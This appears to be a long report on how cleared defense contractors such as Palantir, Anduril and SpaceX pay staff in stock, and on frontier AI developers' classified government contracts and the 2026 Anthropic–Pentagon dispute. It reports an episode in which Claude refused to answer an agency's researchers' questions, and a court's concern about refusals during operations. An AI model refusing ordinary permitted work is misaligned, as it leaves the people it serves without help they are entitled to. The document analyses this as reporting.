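Stock options gain value as the share price rises, but employees need cash to exercise them. Suppose an Anduril engineer has vested options to buy 10,000 shares at $5 each. Anduril's staff could sell shares for $94.80 each in October 2026, so she could pay $50,000 for stock worth $948,000. She would probably owe tax on the difference. If she exercised the options in a month when nobody was buying Anduril shares, she would have to find the money for the purchase and the tax elsewhere.

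Employees pay nothing for the shares they receive from restricted stock units (RSUs), but the tax authorities treat those shares as wages on the day they receive them. At a combined rate of 40 percent, the tax on 10,000 Anduril shares would be about $380,000. Private companies therefore often hold back even fully earned units, as Anthropic did, until the company lists on an exchange or is sold. Palantir did the same before its listing in September 2020, when it had to record about $770 million of share-based pay at once.

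The delay spares employees a tax bill they can't pay, but under many plans the units expire if the company isn't listed or sold within about seven years. A company founded only to run a secret AI project might never be able to list, so its researchers could lose units they had already worked for. A cleared team inside a company that sells other products would not have this problem.

### Selling before a listing, and after

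Anduril opened a tender offer to its employees on October 13, 2026, with closing set for November 9, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anduril tender offer would value it near $90 billion*. That is a period of 20 business days, the minimum under federal securities rules. Employees in 16 countries could take part, so people can own part of a cleared company without being eligible for a clearance.

The price implied that Anduril was worth about $90 billion. Five months earlier, investors had put in $5 billion at a valuation of $61 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). If the number of shares hardly changed, the value of the engineer's 10,000 shares rose from roughly $640,000 to $948,000. Such valuations are less reliable than they look, because they multiply the price of a few shares by the total number of shares. Anduril capped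 its offer at about $1.3 billion, or 1.4 percent of the implied value, and nobody knows what the price would be if many more employees wanted to sell.

The sums have grown fast. Around the start of 2025, Anduril planned an employee tender of only $100 million. Weinberg reports in *Anduril Doubles Revenue and Plans $100 Million Employee Tender* that existing investors could buy the shares, possibly at a discount to the market price. Employees who want cash from a private company may have to accept such a discount.

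SpaceX held tender offers twice a year while it was private, which for many employees was nearly as good as a listing. The price was $212 a share in July 2025 and $421 that December, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SpaceX sets US$800bil valuation, confirms IPO plans* (2025). SpaceX later split each share into five, making those prices equivalent to $42.40 and $84.20. It listed in June 2026 at $135. An employee who sold in July 2025 therefore got less than a third of the listing price, but avoided the risk that the price would fall.

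SpaceX set aside up to 5 percent of the new shares in its listing for chosen employees and people its executives named, an allocation Fortune (2026) values at $3.75 billion. The recipients had to pay the listing price, so the offer was valuable only if the shares rose. Most existing holders had to wait to sell. PitchBook (2026) calculates that only about 4 percent of the shares could trade at first and that the figure would approach 40 percent after 180 days, in December 2026. Musk's stake stays locked until June 2027.

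### What the shares are worth

Palantir has been publicly traded the longest and reports the cost of its share-based pay. *Palantir* (2026), a German summary of its results, puts that cost at $318.9 million for the third quarter of 2026, almost double the amount a year earlier. That rate comes to $1.28 billion a year. Palantir had 3,936 employees at the end of 2024 and has probably grown since, so the average is at most about $324,000 per person a year. With 5,000 employees it would be $255,000. Anthropic's figure, even without its RSUs, was about $830,000.

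As at Anthropic, these values are from the day of the award. Palantir's shares fell from more than $35 in early 2021 to about $6 at the end of 2022, then rose to more than $170 by the end of 2025. Two engineers with the same clearance and equal awards could end up with very different sums depending on when they joined.

| | Palantir | Anduril | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | More than $400 billion at the end of 2025 | About $90 billion in October 2026 | $1.94 trillion just before its third-quarter results in 2026 |
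| Where staff can sell | On an exchange since 2020 | In tender offers | On an exchange since June 2026 |
| Work for the US government | 41 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | Probably most of its revenue | About a fifth of revenue in 2025 |
| Growth in revenue | 96 percent in a year | About 100 percent in 2024 | 161 percent in a year |

SpaceX's value in the table comes from ynet's *בפעם השנייה*, and Palantir's revenue figures come from its own results (Palantir, 2026). None of the government figures separates classified from unclassified work. A contract to launch a weather satellite and one to launch a spy satellite both count as government revenue.

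Palantir's government sales have almost doubled in a year and still supply 41 percent of its revenue, the same share as before. Its sales to American businesses grew faster and passed government sales for the first time in that quarter, at $984 million against $953 million. A year earlier, government sales had led by $486 million to $397 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir U.S. commercial revenue passes government sales* (2026). An analyst who works only on secret military systems at Palantir therefore owns shares whose price increasingly depends on sales to banks, factories and hospitals.

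### Products built before the government orders them

All three companies prefer to develop a product with investors' money and then sell it at a fixed price, so the government usually has no reason to examine engineers' salaries. If the product succeeds, the company can sell it many times without paying to develop it again. The profit goes to shareholders, so the staff's shares gain value when expected profit rises.

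If a contractor on a cost-reimbursement contract finds a cheaper way to do the work, most of the savings go to the government. The fixed fee for research is capped at 15 percent of the estimated cost, while Palantir's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 47 percent of its revenue. This is partly why investors pay far more for a dollar of Palantir's sales than for a dollar of Lockheed's.

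The older defense companies, known as primes because they hold the main contracts for large weapons, also have shares and many fixed-price contracts. But when only one company can build a fighter jet, officials usually examine its costs to set the price. Private development money and a finished product matter more to an AI developer than whether the contract is fixed-price.

NASA contributed $396 million to the development of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and Dragon cargo capsule, paid in fixed installments as SpaceX met agreed milestones, and SpaceX spent a larger amount of its own money. In 2011 NASA used a cost model to estimate that developing the Falcon 9 would have cost almost $4 billion under the agency's usual methods and $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach. SpaceX said it had spent about $300 million on the rocket, plus $90 million on its smaller predecessor. Cost models based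 on older rockets may exaggerate the difference, but that can't explain all of such a large gap.

In return for this freedom, the company bears any losses. In 2014 NASA gave both SpaceX and Boeing fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts. SpaceX has flown crews regularly since 2020, while Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on its Starliner capsule. SpaceX says in its listing prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that most revenue in its space business comes from fixed-price contracts and that it has to absorb any cost overruns. An AI developer that promised the government a model with particular abilities at a fixed price would have an opportunity like SpaceX's, but would also risk losses like Boeing's.

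### Palantir's suit against the Army

The model works only if the government is willing to buy finished products. In late 2015 the Army asked for bids to develop the next version of its intelligence software, the Distributed Common Ground System, under a contract worth about $206 million. Palantir already sold a program that it believed could do the central part of the job, but the Army's terms didn't allow companies to offer a finished product.

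Palantir complained to GAO, which hears disputes over federal contracts. GAO rejected the complaint in May 2016, and Palantir sued in the Court of Federal Claims the next month. It relied on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which requires agencies to buy commercial products where they can. Before asking for bids on something new, an agency must find out whether a commercial product could meet its need, as is or with modifications.

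Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled for Palantir that October. She found that the Army had asked companies about their ability to develop software but had never properly examined whether it could buy a commercial product instead. She barred it from awarding the contract until it had done so, but did not require it to choose Palantir or any other commercial product. An appeals court upheld her decision in 2018. That year the Army let Palantir and Raytheon compete, using existing software, for work worth up to $876 million, and in 2019 it picked Palantir.

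The precedent would help a frontier developer that wanted to sell the government an existing model for use on secret networks, because an agency that preferred to pay a contractor to train a new one would first have to look at the models already for sale. The law would help much less with a model that only the government may have, since such a model has no commercial version to examine.

### Foreign investors and staff with sudden money

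Valuable companies attract foreign investors, and a cleared company has to watch who they are. In 2021 the Chinese company Leo Group announced that it had put $50 million into a fund that was buying SpaceX shares. SpaceX objected after the announcement, and the fund's manager removed Leo, which then sued him in Delaware. SpaceX did not want the connection even though Leo would have had no vote and a negligible part of its stock. A frontier developer with large military contracts would probably become just as selective about its funders.

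The rules on foreign control give more weight to voting power than to the amount invested. Before its merger with SpaceX, xAI had raised capital from state-backed funds in Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman. The merger turned holdings in xAI into SpaceX shares, so SpaceX, a cleared contractor, gained several Gulf investors. Their influence is small because Musk holds about 82 percent of the votes. He owns most of the shares in a class that carries ten votes per share and elects a majority of the board.

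Concentrated control keeps foreign shareholders out of company decisions, but it makes the government depend on whether one man can be trusted with secrets. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Musk had a Top Secret clearance but no access to some of SpaceX's most sensitive government programs. It also reported that company lawyers had advised executives not to seek more access for him. Musk continued to run the company, so an owner can evidently keep control of a firm while knowing little about part of its work. The founder of an AI developer probably would not accept knowing so little about his best model.

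Security officials also look at employees' wealth. Applicants for a clearance have to report bad debts, bankruptcies and foreign property, because people in financial trouble may be easier to bribe. Unexplained wealth also counts against them. Government rules require a person with a Top Secret clearance to report an unusual gain of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance or a lottery prize. A cleared engineer who sold $500,000 of stock in a tender offer might well have to report it. The company's paperwork would show where the money came from, so the rule would be a nuisance but wouldn't keep her from owning shares.

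### When investors learn about secret work

Investors want to know where a company's growth will come from, but sometimes that information is classified. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal saw SpaceX documents that mentioned a classified government contract from 2021 worth $1.8 billion. In them, SpaceX said it expected the contract to become an important part of its revenue but did not name the customer. Reuters later reported that the customer was the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs U.S. spy satellites, and that SpaceX was building a network of hundreds of these satellites.

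Federal securities rules bar listed companies from putting classified information in their filings, even when they would otherwise have to disclose it. Companies can still describe classified business in general terms. SpaceX's prospectus presents Starshield, its satellite service for the government, as a secure network that draws on what the company learned from Starlink. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) lists target tracking, imaging and missile warning among Starshield's uses.

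Cleared employees face a version of the same problem when they sell shares. An employee who knows that a huge secret program is about to end may be breaking insider trading law if she sells before the news is public. The company cannot publish the news, and it cannot quietly bar only the program's members from trading, because colleagues might notice and guess why. Fixed trading periods for the whole workforce help, as do plans in which employees decide months ahead when to sell. At an AI developer, a secret breakthrough could move the share price far more than a canceled satellite would, and nearly everyone on the team would know about it.

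### Export controls and the refugees SpaceX turned away

Rockets and many military products also fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which restrict the export of weapons technology. Showing a controlled drawing to a foreign colleague in California counts as an export, and the employer needs a license for it even if the drawing is not classified. The regulations do not treat American citizens, permanent residents, or people granted refuge or asylum by the United States as foreign. This group is much larger than the group that can get a clearance.

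In August 2023 the Justice Department accused SpaceX of ignoring part of that definition. It alleged that from September 2018 to May 2022 the company discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to hire them because of their status. Musk and other managers had said publicly that export controls allowed SpaceX to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The jobs at issue included cooks and dishwashers as well as engineers.

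SpaceX denied the accusation and sued in Texas, arguing that the administrative judge who would hear the case held the post unconstitutionally. A federal judge halted the proceedings that November, and the Justice Department dropped the case in February 2025, after the change of administration. No court decided whether SpaceX had discriminated. The law the department relied on remains in force.

A frontier developer could make the same mistake on a larger scale. If it took on classified contracts, it could require citizenship for those jobs, but could not safely extend that requirement to the rest of the company as a precaution. Doing so would also exclude a lot of talent. SpaceX tells investors that a significant part of the pool for advanced engineering jobs is international and that hiring has been especially hard in its AI business. If the government put training methods under controls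 like those on rockets, the developer would need licenses for many researchers who already know the methods.

### A cleared contractor that trains frontier models

The merger of SpaceX and xAI took effect on February 2, 2026. xAI had absorbed the social network X the year before. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) links the deal to SpaceX's plans for data centers in orbit. The merger made xAI's researchers colleagues of engineers who launch spy satellites, with the same chief executive and the same stock.

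In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 larger missions in the military's main launch program and all five American crew and cargo flights to the International Space Station. The company says in its prospectus that some of its contracts require a facility clearance and cleared employees, and that it could lose work if clearances are delayed. It also says it might put its own launches ahead of additional government contracts so that it can build its orbital data centers. A laboratory director under an Energy Department contract could hardly announce that. SpaceX has kept control of its priorities because the government needs its rockets and supplies only a fifth of its income.

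SpaceX's pay, shares and management come close to what a classified AI project would want to preserve, but its security clearances cover only particular people and premises. xAI's researchers do not gain clearance just because they now share an employer with cleared staff. Nothing public indicates that the company trains Grok in closed rooms or vets everyone with access to the weights the way the government would. Its prospectus lists model weights among the property that hackers could steal, in much the same terms as any other AI company would use.

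The merger may still make later steps easier. SpaceX already has security officers, rooms approved for classified work and a relationship with the agencies that grant clearances, all of which a new AI company would have to acquire. It could move cleared engineers to a secret AI team and give them the same shares as before. But it would need researchers who know how to train a frontier model, many of whom may be foreign citizens.

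It is also unclear how much of SpaceX's AI business comes from its own models. AI brought in $7.6 billion of the company's $14.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while rockets and other space work brought in $1.8 billion, according to Dünya's *SpaceX'in geliri üçüncü çeyrekte yüzde 161 arttı* (2026). But Anthropic, a competitor, had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, which would make up about half of the AI revenue if it paid that amount throughout the quarter. SpaceX spent more than $16 billion on AI equipment in those three months, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026) reports that its total capital spending exceeded its revenue. Investors would not finance spending on that scale for classified contracts alone.

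### Growth that investors can see

These companies show that cleared staff can hold valuable shares. They are weaker evidence about a project whose most important work is secret. Investors bid up the three stocks because they could see how fast sales were growing, from published accounts or, for Anduril, from figures the company gave them. Without Starlink subscribers at SpaceX and business customers at Palantir, the cleared employees of both companies would hold stock in much smaller government suppliers.

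Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX are also the companies that succeeded. Hundreds of startups have tried to sell technology to the Pentagon, and their employees' options are often worth nothing. A researcher considering a new cleared AI company would have to take that possibility into account, whereas one who joined a cleared team at Anthropic or SpaceX would get stock with a market price.

Most cleared people at these companies probably don't do research whose existence is secret, either. They install Palantir's software on a classified network, prepare a satellite for launch or connect a drone to a military radio system. The data, payload or mission may be classified, but the company advertises the product publicly. It can hire openly for this work and use most of what it learns in later versions for all customers. An employer whose team trained a secret frontier model could do neither, and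 it would have to keep paying that team in shares whose value came from models that other people were allowed to improve and sell.

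## Frontier AI developers' defense and intelligence contracts since 2024

No publicly known government contract has required a frontier AI developer to train a new model from scratch in secret. Since 2024 the developers have trained models in their ordinary offices and data centers and sold the finished models to agencies, sometimes for use on classified networks, so most of their staff have not needed clearances. This arrangement did not affect employees' pay or shares, but in 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic had a dispute over who decides what a model may be used for.

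### What the agencies bought

OpenAI banned military use of its models until January 2024. According to OpenAI employees cited by TechRadar, the Pentagon could still get them because Microsoft had a license to the technology and sold it through its Azure cloud under different rules. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that Anthropic had worked with the CIA since at least late 2023.

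In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon began offering Claude, Anthropic's model, to defense and intelligence agencies. Amazon supplied the cloud, and Palantir put Claude inside its own software, on a system that could hold information up to Secret. Anthropic gained access to this classified network through the two companies, which already had the necessary approvals.

| Date | Product | Customer | Network | Terms |
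|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude, through Palantir and Amazon | Defense and intelligence agencies | Classified, up to Secret | Part of Palantir's service; no public price |
| January 2025 | ChatGPT Gov | Federal agencies | Each agency's own Microsoft cloud | Agency licenses |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's reasoning models | Three nuclear weapons laboratories | Classified, on the Venado supercomputer | Partnership with Los Alamos; no public price |
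| June 2025 | Claude Gov, a version for national security work | Agencies with classified networks | Classified | No public price |
| June and July 2025 | Prototypes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Defense Department | Classified use came under later agreements | Up to $200 million each |
| August 2025 | ChatGPT and Claude | Mainly civilian agencies | Unclassified | One dollar for a year |

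Anthropic adapted Claude Gov to refuse less often when users gave it classified material. OpenAI for Government, also launched in June 2025, was mainly a new name for OpenAI's existing government work. Its first new deal was a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department.

The one-dollar offers went through the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government. Google soon offered its products for 47 cents per agency, and xAI for 42 cents. These prices could not cover the cost of computing, let alone researchers' salaries. The companies presumably hoped that officials would get used to their products and pay full price later.

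The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the Defense Department's agreements with the four companies, drawing on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting," brief officials on their models, forecast the risks of future models and take part in simulated crises. In return, they could receive test data and briefings on military missions and threats, some of them classified.

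These briefings could make it harder to keep secret work separate from the rest of the company. The department wanted the developers to use them in deciding how to build and release their technology. But a cleared employee who learns of a secret threat is not allowed to explain it to the uncleared colleagues who train the next model. At most, she can ask them to give the model a certain ability without saying why.

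### How much money changed hands

The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million on each of the four deals over two years, though news reports often described them as $200 million contracts. The Pentagon committed about $2 million when it signed with OpenAI, and Poulson still gave that figure in the spring of 2026. Cyber Command, the military's hacking branch, had paid OpenAI $3.5 million for training on its platform.

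These figures may be missing later payments. The four deals are other transaction agreements, which Poulson says do not have to appear on the government's main spending website. The older database that did list them now redirects visitors to a site that requires an account.

The known sums are small for a frontier developer. Two million dollars would not cover a year's pay for the researcher in the earlier example, who earns $3 million. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the full $200 million ceiling equals less than two days of its average revenue over that period. The Pentagon described OpenAI's award as a fixed-amount agreement, so the compensation cap could not have affected it.

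### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on January 30, 2025, that it would install OpenAI's o-series models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado, its newest supercomputer. The laboratory planned to move the machine to a classified network and share it with researchers from Livermore and Sandia. NNSA (2025) reported that by August 28 the move was complete and the models were running. Their uses included studying how plutonium ages and checking safeguards against biological threats.

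Los Alamos had to house the weights of OpenAI's model to run it on Venado. An ordinary subscriber sends questions to the developer's computers and never receives the model itself. Anyone with full administrative control of Venado could in principle have copied the weights, unless OpenAI encrypted them in a way that shut administrators out. Los Alamos and NNSA did not say in their announcements who had such control. Most of the scientists could probably only ask the model questions.

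OpenAI said that researchers with security clearances would review how the laboratories used the models and advise on safety. This appears to describe a small group of part-time advisers. The researchers did not have to join Triad, which operates one of the laboratories, so they could keep their OpenAI salaries and shares.

The copy of the model in New Mexico had classified-grade protection, but OpenAI kept the original for its commercial service. A spy who wanted the weights had no reason to attack a nuclear weapons laboratory if OpenAI's offices were easier to get into. The classified network protected the laboratory's questions, its data and the answers it received.

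Venado was also poorly suited to training a competitor to OpenAI's models. It has 2,560 Nvidia GPUs, while xAI's first large cluster, in Memphis, opened in 2024 with about 100,000. Los Alamos could comfortably run a frontier model, but it would have needed a far larger machine, and people who knew how to use it, to build one.

### How many people needed clearances

OpenAI extended its work to the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026. It promises in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that cleared engineers will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will stay "in the loop," but gives no number for either group. A contract amendment that The Intercept obtained allows the engineers to work at the regional and specialized commands that run military operations, and in a theater of war.

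The military has 11 combatant commands, so two or three engineers at each would total 22 to 33 people. OpenAI would need others to maintain the model on the classified network and watch for misuse. Even 100 cleared people would be a small fraction of the company, and they could all be American citizens. These numbers are guesses, but they are much closer to the 81 people who worked on Lockheed's U-2 than to the thousand or more that secret training might involve.

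### Anthropic's two conditions

In January 2026 the Defense Department asked for unrestricted use of Claude for "all lawful purposes," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in either and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal.

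Anthropic and the Pentagon meant different things by surveillance. According to *New York Times* reporting on the last day of talks, summarized in Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, Anthropic would let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law. It also wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use the model on commercial data about Americans, such as location and web browsing records. Agencies can buy much of this data legally, so a contract that allowed every lawful use would not have stopped them from using Claude on it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later wrote that Anthropic had tried to cut the department off from public databases.

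On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, meaning that its products might endanger the systems that used them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the measures barred defense contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

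Anthropic had enough revenue to withstand the dispute. Poulson cites a *Financial Times* report that its projected annual revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March 2026. A contractor that got most of its income from the Pentagon would have had much more reason to sign.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares the results.

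| | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court and date | District court in California, August 27, 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25, 2026 |
| Ruling | The designation was unlawful | The designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
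| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks it | The Pentagon may keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. In March, she had already rejected the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could become a suspected saboteur by disagreeing with the government (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In August, she also reasoned that officials who truly feared sabotage would hardly have kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, as the Pentagon had (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

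The D.C. Circuit appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, after weighing a limited financial loss to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. It also asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov once an agency had deployed it. The majority still ruled for the government because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the judges relied on in particular. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions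 at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths.

Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and nobody showed that it meant harm. The majority held that FASCSA did not require bad intent, but the dissenting judge thought that it did, as in the California case. The majority also disagreed with Lin about the motive. It believed Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

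This reasoning matters for any developer that hopes to keep its training private while selling finished models to secret programs. Uncleared staff in San Francisco decide how Claude responds to dangerous requests before a copy reaches a classified network. If those decisions can make the company a supply chain risk, the Pentagon can pressure the company over them without managing its staff. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, calls the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says it leaves contractors more uncertain.

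The exclusion is narrower than the original ban. If a contracting officer applies the order to a contract, the contractor must remove Claude from its work for the Pentagon but may keep using it elsewhere in the business.

The ruling may not last. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that companies could now be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

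### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic. OpenAI said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract also permits use for "all lawful purposes," the phrase Anthropic had rejected.

The contract wording OpenAI published adds little to existing law. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen it. On March 2, after criticism, the two sides added that the department would not deliberately monitor Americans, including with personal data it had bought. This came close to what Anthropic had asked for. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would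 need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

OpenAI relies more on technical control. It supplies the model only through a cloud, so the military cannot load it onto a drone. It also runs and can update its own safety software, including classifiers that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. This seems to give the company more control than the Venado arrangement, in which the laboratory ran the model on its own machine.

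This control is hard to reconcile with the case against Anthropic. A company that runs and updates filters on a live military system can interrupt the service at least as easily as Anthropic could have by training Claude to refuse. The Pentagon let OpenAI have that ability but objected to Anthropic having a weaker form of it. Michael and Hegseth may have trusted OpenAI more, but that trust could end when the people involved change jobs.

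The Pentagon also wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on a contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed to the outlet that the document was the signed version, then retracted this. The Pentagon now says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, has not received the final text. The document is decent evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but not of what OpenAI agreed to.

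In July OpenAI published general principles for such work, under which it will not support mass domestic surveillance, uses of force without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade legal oversight. Appropriate human judgment does not require people to approve every action by a weapon if they have decided in advance what kinds of target it may engage, where and for how long. Help with choosing targets gets extra scrutiny but is not forbidden. OpenAI calls this consistent with its February ban on directing autonomous weapons, though many readers of that ban would probably have expected a stricter rule.

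### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that elected officials and the commanders under them must control military operations. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote in April that this authority did not belong to "a tech company." An army cannot plan around a supplier that might object mid-campaign, and voters cannot remove Anthropic's executives. Congress and the courts exist to restrain the Pentagon, and they answer to the public in ways a company does not.

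Anthropic's side can reply that AI makes an old legal gap much more important. Agencies could always buy records of people's movements, but they did not have enough analysts to study everyone's, whereas a model can do this cheaply. A company may also know better than its customer that its product is too unreliable to choose targets alone. Sellers normally decide what they will sell, and the Pentagon can buy from somebody else if it dislikes the terms.

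Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, distrusts both sides. She told The Intercept that private companies should not be making the state's decisions about warfare, including those about safeguards. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) likewise says that the democratic process should settle the most important questions, and it supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Until Congress passes such laws, contracts and company policies will have to set the limits.

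The Pentagon had the right to turn down a product with conditions it could not accept, but that does not mean it could punish the seller across the rest of its business. The two rulings together roughly match this distinction, since the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own contracts but the wider ban is blocked.

A company's limits on how its AI is used are also hard to enforce from outside a classified network. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed schoolchildren in Iran, he said he did not know. OpenAI's cleared staff may see more, but the company can act only on what security rules let them report, and most of its executives and safety researchers would not be allowed to hear the details.

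### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon found it inconvenient to stop using Claude but did so fairly quickly. In March the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Central Command was still using the model in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This included everything on Maven, the Palantir system that helps commanders find and choose targets.

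Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he had every reason to praise the replacements. He argued more convincingly that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because its supplier might have fallen behind competitors.

The Pentagon now has plenty of alternatives. Google, OpenAI and xAI, which SpaceX owns, agreed to classified use of their models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Reflection have since signed similar agreements, according to Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI*. Reflection, a startup, plans to publish its models' weights, so the Pentagon could change what the models refuse to do itself instead of negotiating.

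SpaceX can put its own plans ahead of government launches because nobody else can replace its rockets, a protection Anthropic did not have. A developer that sells the Pentagon one of several similar models keeps control of its company but has little power to impose conditions. A clearly better model would strengthen the developer's position but also give the government more reason to want control of the company.

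A finished model can also be less useful on government systems than outside them. One official told Vincent that he could use Claude at home to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI service, did not let him build agents or connect the model to his email. Researchers who moved into a classified project might lose a lot of time to restrictions like these, particularly if they now use AI for much of their programming.

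### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform, an effort called the Genesis Mission. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Congress had already given the department $150 million, available through 2026, to build models with industry.

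*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains what AI developers and the national laboratories gain from working together. Developers are running short of good training data. The laboratories have decades of experimental results, and their supercomputers can simulate nuclear reactions or aging materials to produce data that exists nowhere else. Models trained on this data could then suggest the next experiments.

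Los Alamos brought a finished model to its classified data. Genesis could instead send laboratory data to the developers who train models. That poses little risk when the data is unclassified chemistry. But if a developer wanted to train on weapons simulations, it would have to do so on a classified network, and the resulting model would probably be classified too, so the developer could not sell it. The researchers who built the model would also need clearances.

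CSIS warns that sharing data among companies, universities and laboratories gives hackers more places to attack, and that they will tend to choose the least protected partner. An intruder trying only to steal a company's model weights might appear to be spying on nuclear weapons, which could provoke a much harsher American response. CSIS recommends that the most sensitive data never leave the laboratories.

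Trump ordered the department to write rules on who owns discoveries made with outside partners. Those rules will matter more to developers than the $150 million, because few of them could accept the patent terms AT&T accepted at Sandia.

The Department of Energy is also planning computers big enough to train AI models. In October 2025 it announced a system with 100,000 Nvidia processors for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Argonne mostly does open science, so this system would not by itself give the government a classified site for training frontier models.

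### Government tests of new models

Government experts also examine models to learn what harm they could do. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major models before release. The same year the National Nuclear Security Administration began testing whether Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge, working in a Top Secret setting.

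The nuclear tests show how a developer can use classified expertise without getting security clearances for its engineers. Much of what NNSA's specialists knew about which questions were worrying was classified, so they gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its technical staff could legally see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates suspicious conversations from ordinary questions about topics such as nuclear power or medicine.

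Testing has since moved closer to the intelligence agencies. An executive order of June 2, 2026, on AI and cybersecurity set up voluntary tests run by the NSA, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August the White House was also working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc." OpenAI has backed federal testing but suggested that the Commerce Department's center could host it.

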